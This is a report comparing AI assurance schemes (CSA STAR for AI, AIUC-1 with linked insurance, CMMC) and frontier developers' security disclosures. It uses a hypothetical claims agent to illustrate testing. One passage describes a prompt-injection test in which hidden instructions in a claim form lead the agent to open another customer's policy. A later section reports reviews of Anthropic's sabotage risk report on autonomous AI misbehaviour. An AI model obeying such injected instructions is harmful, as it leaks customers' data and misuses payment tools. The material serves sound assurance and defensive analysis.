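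Neither standard requires a company to adopt every control it lists. ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and a company records which ones it uses, and why it left out the others, in a *statement of applicability*. The insurer should ask Tarnbrook for this document, because a certificate alone won't show which controls Tarnbrook left out.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may have checked how Tarnbrook's process for managing AI risks handled prompt injection, from the risk assessment to the chosen defence. But Tarnbrook could have assessed the risk, accepted it and still earned the certificate. CSA claims only that ISO/IEC 42001 shows that "the management system exists".

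In Bregkou's comparison of the two documents, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and omits five. These figures don't mean that an ISO auditor has tested 145 controls at any particular company.

The auditor works for a *certification body*, which the vendor pays. An accreditation body such as UKAS checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. IEC (2025) published additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which are meant to show that certifiers are competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff needed their own competence criteria because the market was new. According to the AI Standards Hub, the rules were also meant to make certificates from different certifiers comparable.

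ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023 and ISO/IEC 42006 from 2025, so certifiers issued the earliest certificates before the second standard existed. Companies can also buy certificates from unaccredited bodies. The insurer can usually look up a certifier's accreditation on the accreditation body's website. Even when the certifier is accredited, the accreditation body doesn't repeat the audit of Tarnbrook.

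### How Level 2 changed in its first year

CSA opened Level 2 on 20 November 2025 and called it an initial version. To qualify, a vendor submitted an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which showed that an outside auditor had checked its management system, and a questionnaire that had passed Valid-AI-ted's automated grading. Nobody outside the company had to test the questionnaire answers, so Tarnbrook could have reached Level 2 with its filter switched off.

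Companies did not always make this clear. Andesite, which sells AI tools for security teams, announced that it was the third company in the world to reach Level 2, after an "independent assessment" of its AI security, risk management and governance. Andesite dated the announcement January 2025, presumably meaning 2026, since Level 2 did not exist before November 2025. The ISO audit was independent, but a reader could easily have assumed that the auditor had also tested the controls in the matrix.

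CSA issued rules for a stronger version on 5 March 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) applies to certification bodies that assess the matrix as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit or both. The rules add to ISO/IEC 42006 and its information security counterpart, ISO/IEC 27006-1.

The new routes took longer to appear in public guidance. On 10 August, Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026) still listed ISO/IEC 42001 as a prerequisite, with ISO/IEC 27001 "where applicable". Two days later Colby, who works for an audit firm, wrote that Level 2 required ISO/IEC 42001. By 26 October, Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) accepted a certificate against either standard.

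The Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* now offers four routes to Level 2, starting from ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or a SOC 2 examination. In each case, the outside firm now also assesses the vendor against the matrix, which is a much bigger change than the choice of standards. The vendor still has to pass Valid-AI-ted.

A vendor on the new ISO/IEC 27001 route doesn't need an AI management system. If Tarnbrook took this route, the insurer would have evidence about Tarnbrook's security, but not an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor's view of how the company governs AI more broadly. Two vendors with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have passed different audits.

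For the ISO routes, the auditor must now submit the certificate to the registry, so a vendor can no longer upload an altered one on its own.

The public descriptions of Level 2 have changed less than the rules. In early 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* said the original version brought "third-party-verified AI assurance" to the programme. *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* (Catugal, 2026) used almost the same words in November 2026 and reported Level 2 as a new launch. A customer who sees a Level 2 badge should check when the vendor earned it and ask whether the auditor assessed the matrix.

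CSA also plans an annex on catastrophic AI risks. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), pilot assessments are expected in the first half of 2027 and the first public registry entries in the second half.

### What the registry makes public

Anyone can search the registry without signing a confidentiality agreement. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, the registry publishes each vendor's level, badges and submitted documents, so a customer can read a vendor's own answers before contacting it. This makes the registry far more open than SOC 2. But a vendor that describes its filter in detail also helps attackers get around it, so some vendors may write less than they would in a private report.

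Valid-AI-ted sends its detailed scores only to the vendor. RegScale, a compliance software company, chose to publicise its 97.7% on the cloud questionnaire, as TechIntelPro's *RegScale Achieves CSA STAR Valid-AI-ted Designation* (2025) reports. Vendors that barely passed have little reason to do the same. Customers also can't see from a badge how many attempts the vendor needed. At Level 2, the auditor submits a certificate, so a customer who wants the detailed findings will probably have to ask the vendor.

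The AI companies on the registry offer very different evidence:

- **Level 1, self-assessment.** KapitalGPT, which teaches finance and data science, posted its AI questionnaire in April 2026, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for KapitalGPT* (2026). Breakout Learning, an education company, has also announced a Level 1 listing.
- **Level 1, Valid-AI-ted.** Valkit.ai, which sells compliance software to life sciences companies, passed the automated grading in March, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Valkit.ai* (2026).
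- **Level 2.** Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify, in November 2025. Andesite followed, and Theta Lake (2026) announced its own Level 2 in May. Maven AGI, which makes customer service agents, also had a Level 2 entry by August.

All five Level 2 companies qualified before the October guide. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Maven AGI Inc* (2026) lists a graded questionnaire plus ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for Maven's Level 2, which matches the original rules. But the description beside it refers to a certification that uses both ISO standards "together with" the matrix. A customer could reasonably conclude from this that an auditor had assessed Maven against the matrix, which the original rules didn't require.

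Some well-known AI companies are on the registry without any STAR for AI level. In March 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under the heading "STAR Level 2, Third-Party Audit". By December, it was under "Partner Entries", the heading for certificates issued outside CSA's programme. The entry kept its original date of October 2025, so only the label had changed. A customer searching for Level 2 companies might have counted Anthropic in March but would not have in December.

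In March, Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire on ordinary cloud security but no AI questionnaire, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI* (2025). Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for EnterpriseGPT* (2025) shows that EnterpriseGPT, a generative AI platform from the Saudi telecoms company stc, had only the cloud questionnaire in October.

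OpenAI's entry for its API and business versions of ChatGPT was weaker still. In August 2026 it consisted of a cloud questionnaire from June 2025, which CSA had marked "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not renewed it in time. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) says the label doesn't necessarily mean the company fails to comply, and suggests that customers ask it for an update. A customer worried about prompt injection should also ask OpenAI for the AI questionnaire.

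## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents linked to insurance

To earn an AIUC-1 certificate, a vendor must have outsiders attack its AI agent and repeat the attacks at least every three months. The scheme owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also arranges insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to test honestly, because it loses money when a certified agent causes a loss.

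AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that the company had raised $40 million. AIUC also funds AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

### What the standard covers

The July 2026 version of the standard has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example | What outsiders test at least quarterly |
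|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | Nothing |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection | Resistance to attacks, including prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block offensive or deceptive output | Harmful, out-of-scope and other high-risk output |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers | Made-up answers and misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each change of model | Nothing |
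| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks | Nothing |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for these quarterly tests. For the rest, an auditor looks at evidence of the vendor's safeguards and procedures. The requirements break down into controls, and Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing, shows 65 mandatory and 65 optional ones.

AIUC-1 covers more than security. If Tarnbrook's agent invented a diagnosis that was not in a doctor's letter, HITRUST would class that as a safety problem outside its certificate, but AIUC-1 has a requirement and a test for it. AIUC-1 covers the insurer's original question, who can change the training data, in less detail. Training datasets appear only as one example of what a vendor's access rules might restrict.

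To meet the two requirements in the society area, a vendor must "implement or document" guardrails. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent critique, the security executive Zeltser advises buyers to check what testing supports the safety and society areas, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements.

### Who audits and who attacks

An outside audit firm assesses the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the file. AIUC describes this division in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The audit firm Sensiba says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs.

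The standard asks vendors to appoint "expert third parties" for the tests. AIUC counts as a third party to Tarnbrook, but it also wrote the standard and decides who passes.

Schellman was the first approved audit firm. Coalfire (2026) announced its provisional accreditation in May, Sensiba also has provisional status, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the controls audit. AIUC approves these firms itself, and no outside body such as UKAS accredits them for this work. Zeltser adds that the vendor chooses its auditor, so auditors could face the same pressure to please clients that worries SOC 2 accountants.

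Bramwell reports that the AICPA and AIUC call their joint offering with SOC 2 the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The accountant's part may well be independent, but AIUC has a commercial interest in its certificate.

### One requirement, from attack to report

AIUC gave the FSB a hypothetical example about an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and it transfers easily to Tarnbrook. Requirement D003 covers the safeguards on an agent's tools. Tarnbrook would show the auditor three things:

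- the configuration that limits which tools the agent can use
- the limits on the number or size of its transactions
- the records of its tool calls

Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional control under D003. Tarnbrook currently has an employee approve every payment, but it could stop doing so and still meet D003, even though the insurer may well regard that approval as the most important safeguard.

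Requirement D004 covers the outside test. Suppose AIUC submits a claim form with hidden instructions to release a payment. The agent tries, but it is configured only to draft payments, so the attempt fails. A second form contains instructions to look up another customer's policy, and the lookup succeeds. Tarnbrook restricts each lookup to the policy named in the claim, and AIUC repeats the attack to check that the fix works.

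In AIUC's example, the report records what counted as a pass, what the tester found, how the vendor fixed it, the result of the retest and the remaining risk. The insurer could learn from the report, but not from the certificate alone, that the agent had once opened the wrong customer's file.

The published requirements and controls for these tests set no maximum failure rate. Podcast notes on Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with AIUC and Schellman, describe the test as pass or fail against thousands of attacks, so the insurer should ask what pass threshold AIUC applied to Tarnbrook.

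### What happens between tests

A certificate lasts 12 months, with a full audit once a year and technical tests at least every three months. This schedule suits AI agents better than an annual audit alone. If Tarnbrook's engineers switched off the prompt injection filter in March, a tester who sent the agent hidden instructions in April would have a good chance of noticing.

But if the engineers switched it off the day after a test, the agent could run unprotected for about three months. The standard requires the vendor to approve major changes, such as a new model or the removal of a guardrail, and to test them internally, but it does not require a new outside test each time. In its advice to the FSB, AIUC recommended that banks reassess the affected parts of a system when its model, prompts, tools or permissions change. A customer could reasonably ask a certified vendor to do the same.

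The consequences of a failed retest are also unclear. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC has no public procedure or grace period for fixing failures, though Mindgard sells continuous testing and so benefits if vendors worry about this. Zeltser advises customers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Certified companies and what they publish

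ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to earn the certificate. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents do audit and advisory work, followed in May. In August, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to be certified, for one platform, aIQ Capture.

Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase appear in publicity for AIUC-1 because they contributed expertise to the standard. That does not mean they hold certificates.

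Companies mostly publicise the number of tests. KPMG reports more than 900, covering prompt injection, made-up answers and other risks, and Fieldguide refers to thousands of scenarios. A customer would learn more from how many attacks succeeded and how serious they were.

Totals can also mislead because they combine different kinds of attack. Suppose Tarnbrook's agent fails to block one in every 200 attempts to misuse its payment tool. If AIUC made 900 independent attempts to misuse that tool, it would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one succeed. If only 40 of the 900 attempts targeted payments, the chance of seeing a payment failure would be about 18%. The insurer should therefore ask how many tests targeted the tools that Tarnbrook's agent has.

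### What the insurance covers and who pays

Certification and insurance are separate products. A certified vendor may buy a policy, but it doesn't have to.

ElevenLabs bought the first AIUC policy. It covers data leaks and financial losses from made-up answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. If an agent obeys hidden instructions and pays a false claim, the loss might fall into neither category, so the policy's exact wording would matter a great deal to Tarnbrook's customers. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC said at its launch that its policies would cover up to $50 million in losses.

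A licensed insurer, known as the *carrier*, appears to issue the policies and pay any claims. Citing media reports, Mindgard says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer itself and that it designs, prices and sells the policies on the carrier's behalf. Reports have named Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one of the companies behind the policies. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

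The carrier is a relying party, like Tarnbrook's customers, but it has more ways to act on the evidence. A customer mostly decides whether to buy the agent, while an underwriter who sees a mediocre test result can raise the premium, lower the coverage limit or exclude a particular kind of loss.

The underwriter also has better information than the customer. AIUC runs the tests and prices the policies, so it can see every attack that succeeded, including those the vendor later fixed. How much of this the carrier sees depends on its agreement with AIUC. The customer sees the certificate and whatever report the vendor agrees to share. The standard calls for vendors to restrict access to their attack tests because the details would help a real attacker. Later, AIUC and the carrier will learn about claims that never become public.

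A customer can get some of this information by asking to see the insurance policy. If the policy excludes unauthorised payments, for example, the underwriter may have doubted the control against them, although the exclusion could also be standard wording.

### Does the insurance keep the tests honest?

The argument for linking certification to insurance is that an insurer who wrongly passes a weak agent may have to pay for the damage out of its own capital, whereas an auditor who does so still collects the fee. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues on these grounds for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers.

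AIUC's arrangement differs from that proposal in two ways. Insurance is voluntary, so if Tarnbrook buys only the certificate, nobody involved in the testing has to pay when its agent fails. And if Mindgard's description is right, the carrier bears most of the financial risk, while AIUC does the testing.

AIUC's interests and the carrier's can diverge over a single client. Suppose, using invented figures, that Tarnbrook pays AIUC $30,000 for certification and buys a policy with a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps 20%. The tests suggest that the agent has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million loss that year. The carrier would receive $80,000 and pay out $250,000 on average, so it should refuse the business or charge far more. AIUC would earn $50,000 if the sale went ahead.

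AIUC has a stronger interest in accuracy over several years, because heavy losses would reduce any commission tied to results and might lead the carrier to stop working with it. The founders make a similar argument in reply to Zeltser, who compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. The security researcher Zack Korman goes further than Zeltser, arguing that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

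The insurer's incentive is weakest for the worst failures. Neely says AIUC's business rests on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, the other $150 million would fall on the vendor, its customers or anyone else the agent had harmed. The insurer therefore has no direct financial reason to distinguish an agent that might cause a $50 million loss from one that might cause a $200 million loss.

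Pricing is also difficult because insurers have little history to go on. ElevenLabs' policy dates only from early 2026. If 50 insured agents each had a 2% chance of a serious loss in a year, and the losses were independent, the chance of no serious losses that year would be about 36%. A first year without serious losses would therefore be weak evidence that the tests work.

Losses may not be independent, either. Many vendors build on the same few models, so one new attack could work against dozens of insured agents in the same week. AIUC warned the FSB about such shared dependencies. It also warned that relying on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC itself, since a gap in its tests could affect every agent it certifies.

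Bolivar (2026) reports in *Insurance moves* that one in five policyholders has already filed an AI-related claim. This may not mean insurers have more relevant experience, because "AI-related" can cover very different claims. S&P Global includes copyright disputes, such as the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. Those claims don't help an underwriter estimate how often a customer service agent will leak data.

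### Insurers outside the scheme

S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that the large insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. An exclusion for all AI losses would apply equally to certified and untested agents.

Others see a market, including Armilla, which has authority to write policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. It sells only AI liability cover, including for made-up answers and declining model performance. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, emphasises the company's own technical expertise in AI risk. There is little public sign so far that Armilla or other insurers outside AIUC's programme ask for an AIUC-1 certificate.

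Tarnbrook's ordinary liability policy may therefore exclude its claims agent, whether or not the agent is certified. The insurer that wants to buy the agent should ask to see both policies before relying on either, and check which would pay if the agent released money to the wrong person.

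## US defence contractors: from self-attestation to certified assessors

Most US defence contractors still score their own security, because the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) suspended its main requirement for outside assessment in July 2026. The department had spent about six years preparing to replace self-attestation. The requirement, part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), would have made an assessor's certificate a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026.

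Unusually for a scheme owner, the department is also the main party relying on the assessments, so its own information is at risk if an assessor passes a contractor with weak security. The department designed CMMC for ordinary information security, and Congress has since told it to add requirements for AI.

### Three levels, and who assesses at each

CMMC mainly protects *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which isn't secret but which holders must safeguard under laws or government policies. Export-controlled technical data often qualifies. Contractors that hold CUI must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the US standards agency.

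The type of assessment depends on how sensitive the information is. This table is based on the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025).

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information that needs protection but isn't CUI | 15 | The contractor |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI that is not critical to national security | 110 | The contractor |
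| 2, certified | CUI that is critical to national security | 110 | An authorised assessor firm |
| 3 | CUI for the department's highest-priority programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more | An assessor firm, then a government team for the extra 24 |

The department picks the level for each contract, so a contractor can't choose an easier scheme, as Tarnbrook could when it sold to the insurer. The contractor also has less control over the scope. According to eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the text of the federal regulation, an assessment covers systems that handle the protected information, systems that secure those systems, and anything not isolated from them. Tarnbrook could leave out its research cluster only if the cluster held no protected information and was properly isolated. But at certified Level 2, the contractor still hires and pays the assessor.

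A perfect Level 2 score is 110, and there are 110 requirements. Average scores have been negative in some past years, so failing some requirements must deduct more than one point. A contractor must satisfy every applicable objective under a requirement to meet it, whereas HITRUST gives partial credit.

The pass mark is 80%, or 88 points, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). The contractor must also have certain baseline controls in place, whatever its score. If it passes with some requirements unmet, it gets a "conditional" status and must close every gap within 180 days. This is much stricter than HITRUST's ai1, under which Tarnbrook could have left seven failed controls unfixed for the full year of its certificate.

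Each year, a senior executive known as the *affirming official* must also confirm that the company still complies. This official can't assume the last assessment covers everything that has happened since.

### Who checks the assessors

The Cyber AB, a non-profit, authorises the assessor firms, and the regulation allows only one such body at a time. The department pays it nothing under their contract, and firms that want to become assessors pay application and activation fees.

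A candidate firm must pass a background check and a review of foreign ownership, carry insurance, and have a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on staff or under contract. A government team also checks the firm's own systems against NIST SP 800-171. An assessment firm sees how its clients protect military information, so one with weak security would be a useful target for spies.

The Inspector General examined 11 authorised firms and found that the Cyber AB had not applied all of these rules. It had authorised four firms without verifying that their quality leads were certified, and two without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file. For all 11, it had not adequately checked that the team included both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. The department had not noticed because it had no process for checking the Cyber AB's work.

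The audit doesn't show that any of the 11 firms gave a contractor the wrong score. But a certificate's reliability depends on the people who did the testing, and nobody had properly confirmed who they were. The Inspector General made ten recommendations, and the department had not agreed to or fully addressed five of them when the audit came out in January 2025.

### What the department sees and what other companies see

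After an outside assessment, the contractor receives the assessor's findings report, and the department receives it through a government system. The contractor can't send the department only a short letter and keep the scores to itself, which Chinstrap could do with its customers under HITRUST's scheme.

The department records the contractor's status in its Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the database where contractors also post their own scores. Contracting officers are supposed to check SPRS before awarding a contract, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

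Other companies learn less. A large contractor often passes protected information to subcontractors and must first verify their status, according to SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap*. A subcontractor can show a certificate only if an outside firm or the government assessed it, because the regulation doesn't provide one for self-assessments. The large contractor has to ask the subcontractor which requirements it failed, much as the insurer had to ask Tarnbrook.

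### How accurate are the scores contractors give themselves?

In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors for CyberSheath, which sells them compliance services. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

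Even if every score was accurate, the average contractor was 37 points short of the Level 2 pass mark. Only 1% of contractors felt completely prepared for certification.

The fall in confidence is harder to interpret. Some contractors may have scored themselves carelessly. But the survey took place six months before the planned deadline, when many were probably checking their controls more closely than before, and that alone may have made them trust their old scores less. The survey measured contractors' doubts about their scores, not how many scores were wrong or by how much.

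To measure how accurate self-assessment is, someone would have to pick contractors at random, have an assessor rescore them before they could fix anything, and compare the results with the contractors' own scores. Using only companies that volunteer for certification would probably make self-assessment look too accurate, since the best-prepared companies are likely to volunteer first.

Outside assessors may find problems that contractors miss. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, cites industry reports that CMMC assessors have uncovered export-control violations the contractors didn't know about. These reports are a reason to do the comparison, but they can't replace it because the alert gives no count.

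CMMC may also have made self-reported scores less trustworthy. In earlier years, contractors only had to submit a score, even an imperfect one, according to Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026*. A company with a score of 40 could report that and keep bidding. Now that a contract can depend on reaching 88, the same company has a strong reason to inflate its score.

### When a false score breaks the law

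The main deterrent is the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that makes false claims for payment. A contractor's annual affirmation is a statement to the government, so a false one can make the contractor liable under the act. "Reckless disregard" for the truth is enough, so the government doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie. Employees can sue their employer on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

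Fuentes and colleagues describe two recent settlements. One contractor paid $4.6 million over inflated scores in SPRS, and another paid $875,000 over missing security controls and false assessment scores. Because prosecutors and whistleblowers choose which cases to pursue, two settlements don't show how common inflated scores are.

The department estimates that a small business spends $148,200 in the first year on fixing its systems to meet the standard. Suppose a company skips that work, claims a passing score, and would have to pay $875,000 if caught. It saves money on average unless its chance of being caught is above about 17%. With a $4.6 million settlement, that threshold falls to about 3%. Real cases also bring legal fees and lost contracts, which lower both thresholds. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often the government catches false claims, which depends a good deal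 on whether employees report them.

This makes a defence contractor's self-attestation stronger evidence than Tarnbrook's questionnaire answers. If one of those answers were false, Tarnbrook's insurer would probably have to rely on its contract, while an executive who signs a false CMMC affirmation risks action by the Justice Department and being reported by a colleague who knows the truth. But the act mostly punishes contractors after the fact, when their drawings may already have been stolen, whereas an assessor might find the weakness first.

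Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension has increased contractors' legal risk. Without a record of passing an outside assessment, a company that is later accused of lying has only its own paperwork to show. Their firm, Holland & Knight, sells advice on this problem, but the argument is plausible because reckless disregard is harder to allege against a company that paid an outsider to check.

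### Cost, and too few assessors

The department suspended the outside assessments mainly because of their effect on small companies. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the costs prohibitive and said there were too few assessors to do the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

The department estimates that an outside assessment costs about $105,000. For a small business, that is about 41% of the combined first-year cost of fixing its systems and having them assessed. For a larger company, which spends an estimated $543,400 on the fixes, it is about 16%. The suspension saves contractors only the assessment fee, because they must still meet all 110 requirements.

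The Small Business Administration has cited costs of nearly $600,000 for one company. That is more than twice the total of the department's estimates for a small business, so it is probably at the high end of the range. In the CyberSheath survey, 77% of contractors described their compliance budgets as "just right" or more than enough, although those budgets may not have included an outside assessment.

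Assessors are in short supply. ExecutiveGov reports that the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms by December 2025, and that the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found no documented plan for what to do if they couldn't meet demand. The only count of certificates comes from a vendor's blog, LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026), which put the total at about 1,042 among 76,598 contractors in early 2026, or 1.4%. If all the others needed an outside assessment, each of the 92 firms would have to do more than 800. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) linked the shortage to long waits and high fees.

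In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that Davies had also criticised CMMC for checking security at one point in time and ignoring the machinery on production lines. Contractors also complain that the department labels CUI inconsistently. A company that can't tell which files are protected can't set the scope correctly, and an assessor would struggle with the same files.

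These are reasons to change the scheme, but most apply to self-assessment too. A self-reported score is also a snapshot and covers the same 110 requirements.

### Since the suspension

The department set up a task force to review CMMC within 60 days and asked industry for comments. Davies said more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses favoured putting the requirement on hold and "seeking some level of reform". That wording combines two views, and many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Assessor firms, which stood to earn the fees, asked how contractors would now prove they follow the rules.

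In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB defended private assessors but accepted that the scheme could reduce duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked industry about "optimizing self-attestation capabilities", so it may not bring back outside assessment in its old form.

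*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October. The suspension was still in force on 2 November, according to the security company Agency. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm has since sued the department, arguing that it bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the checks. The department had set out the timetable in a federal regulation but suspended it by memo.

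Some contractors are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. The department can still require an outside assessment for a particular contract, though it has told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open tenders.

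### Section 1513 and AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the framework must cover cybersecurity and physical security, and the department must then build it into its procurement rules and CMMC. It would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

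The duty applies first to the department, and contractors will have new obligations only once the framework is part of the rules. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the department must weigh the costs of its security requirements against their benefits. The same cost-benefit argument stopped the outside assessments.

CMMC already covers some AI systems, but only because of the information they handle. If the department bought a version of Tarnbrook's agent to read repair records that contain CUI, the servers that process those records would be in scope, but an isolated cluster that held the model's weights and no protected information would not. The 110 requirements date from 2020 and cover general matters such as access and monitoring, so an assessor could check all of them without sending the agent a hidden instruction.

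The existing rules do cover one common mistake: employees pasting CUI into an AI service that lacks FedRAMP authorisation, the government's approval for cloud services. OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* warns that a company whose employees do this may be affirming compliance it doesn't have. An executive who signs the annual affirmation should therefore know which chatbots the staff use.

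Congress expected a plan for the framework, with a timetable and budget, in June 2026. It is unclear whether the department delivered one. Neither its July announcement of the CMMC review nor the seven questions it put to industry mention the AI framework. Davies did mention frontier AI models in September, but as a source of faster attacks on contractors.

Congress has told the department to put its AI requirements into a scheme whose outside assessments are on hold. If the department added them today, most AI contractors would score themselves and their executives would affirm the result. A false affirmation could bring liability under the False Claims Act. A frontier AI developer that sells to the military would have to meet these requirements in addition to its duties under other laws.

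## What frontier AI developers show to regulators and the public

A break-in could do more damage at a frontier AI developer than at most companies, because a thief with the weights could run its models without safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe how they protect their models. Outsiders have examined the models' behavior in some depth, but they have published very little on whether the weights are well protected.

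### Certificates on products, and the weights behind them

All three developers sell to businesses and provide ordinary evidence, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, for their commercial services. Suppose Tarnbrook had built its claims agent on a model rented from one of them. The insurer could ask for the SOC 2 report on the rented service and learn who can read customers' prompts. But the report could leave out the machines where the developer trains its next model, much as Tarnbrook tried to leave out its research cluster.

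Readers depend mostly on developers' own accounts of how they protect model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described measures against thieves who don't work for a government. It limits how fast data can leave its network, controls the software on staff computers, and requires two people to authorise certain actions. The speed limit helps protect weights because the files are large. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. An assessor could test this control by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size.

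Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic now requires its own security to protect against insiders too, and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The policy names SL4, a level on a scale from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. About two of the 100-odd pages in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cover the security of model weights. Anthropic redacted the appendix just before that section.

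OpenAI's checks are also largely internal. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a training run. OpenAI says it is still building towards these, and they are a detailed form of self-attestation until an outsider tests the evidence.

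### What outsiders have reviewed

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed two of Anthropic's documents in early 2026, including its sabotage risk report. In that report, Anthropic argues that its model Claude Opus 4.6 poses no significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted version and other materials. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic's report has a section on the security of model weights, so METR may know more about those controls than the public does. But METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and the supporting documents, and did not test the security controls.

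The other review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was less favourable. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR saw non-public material for this review too and still published a negative conclusion, which gives readers more reason to trust it as a reviewer.

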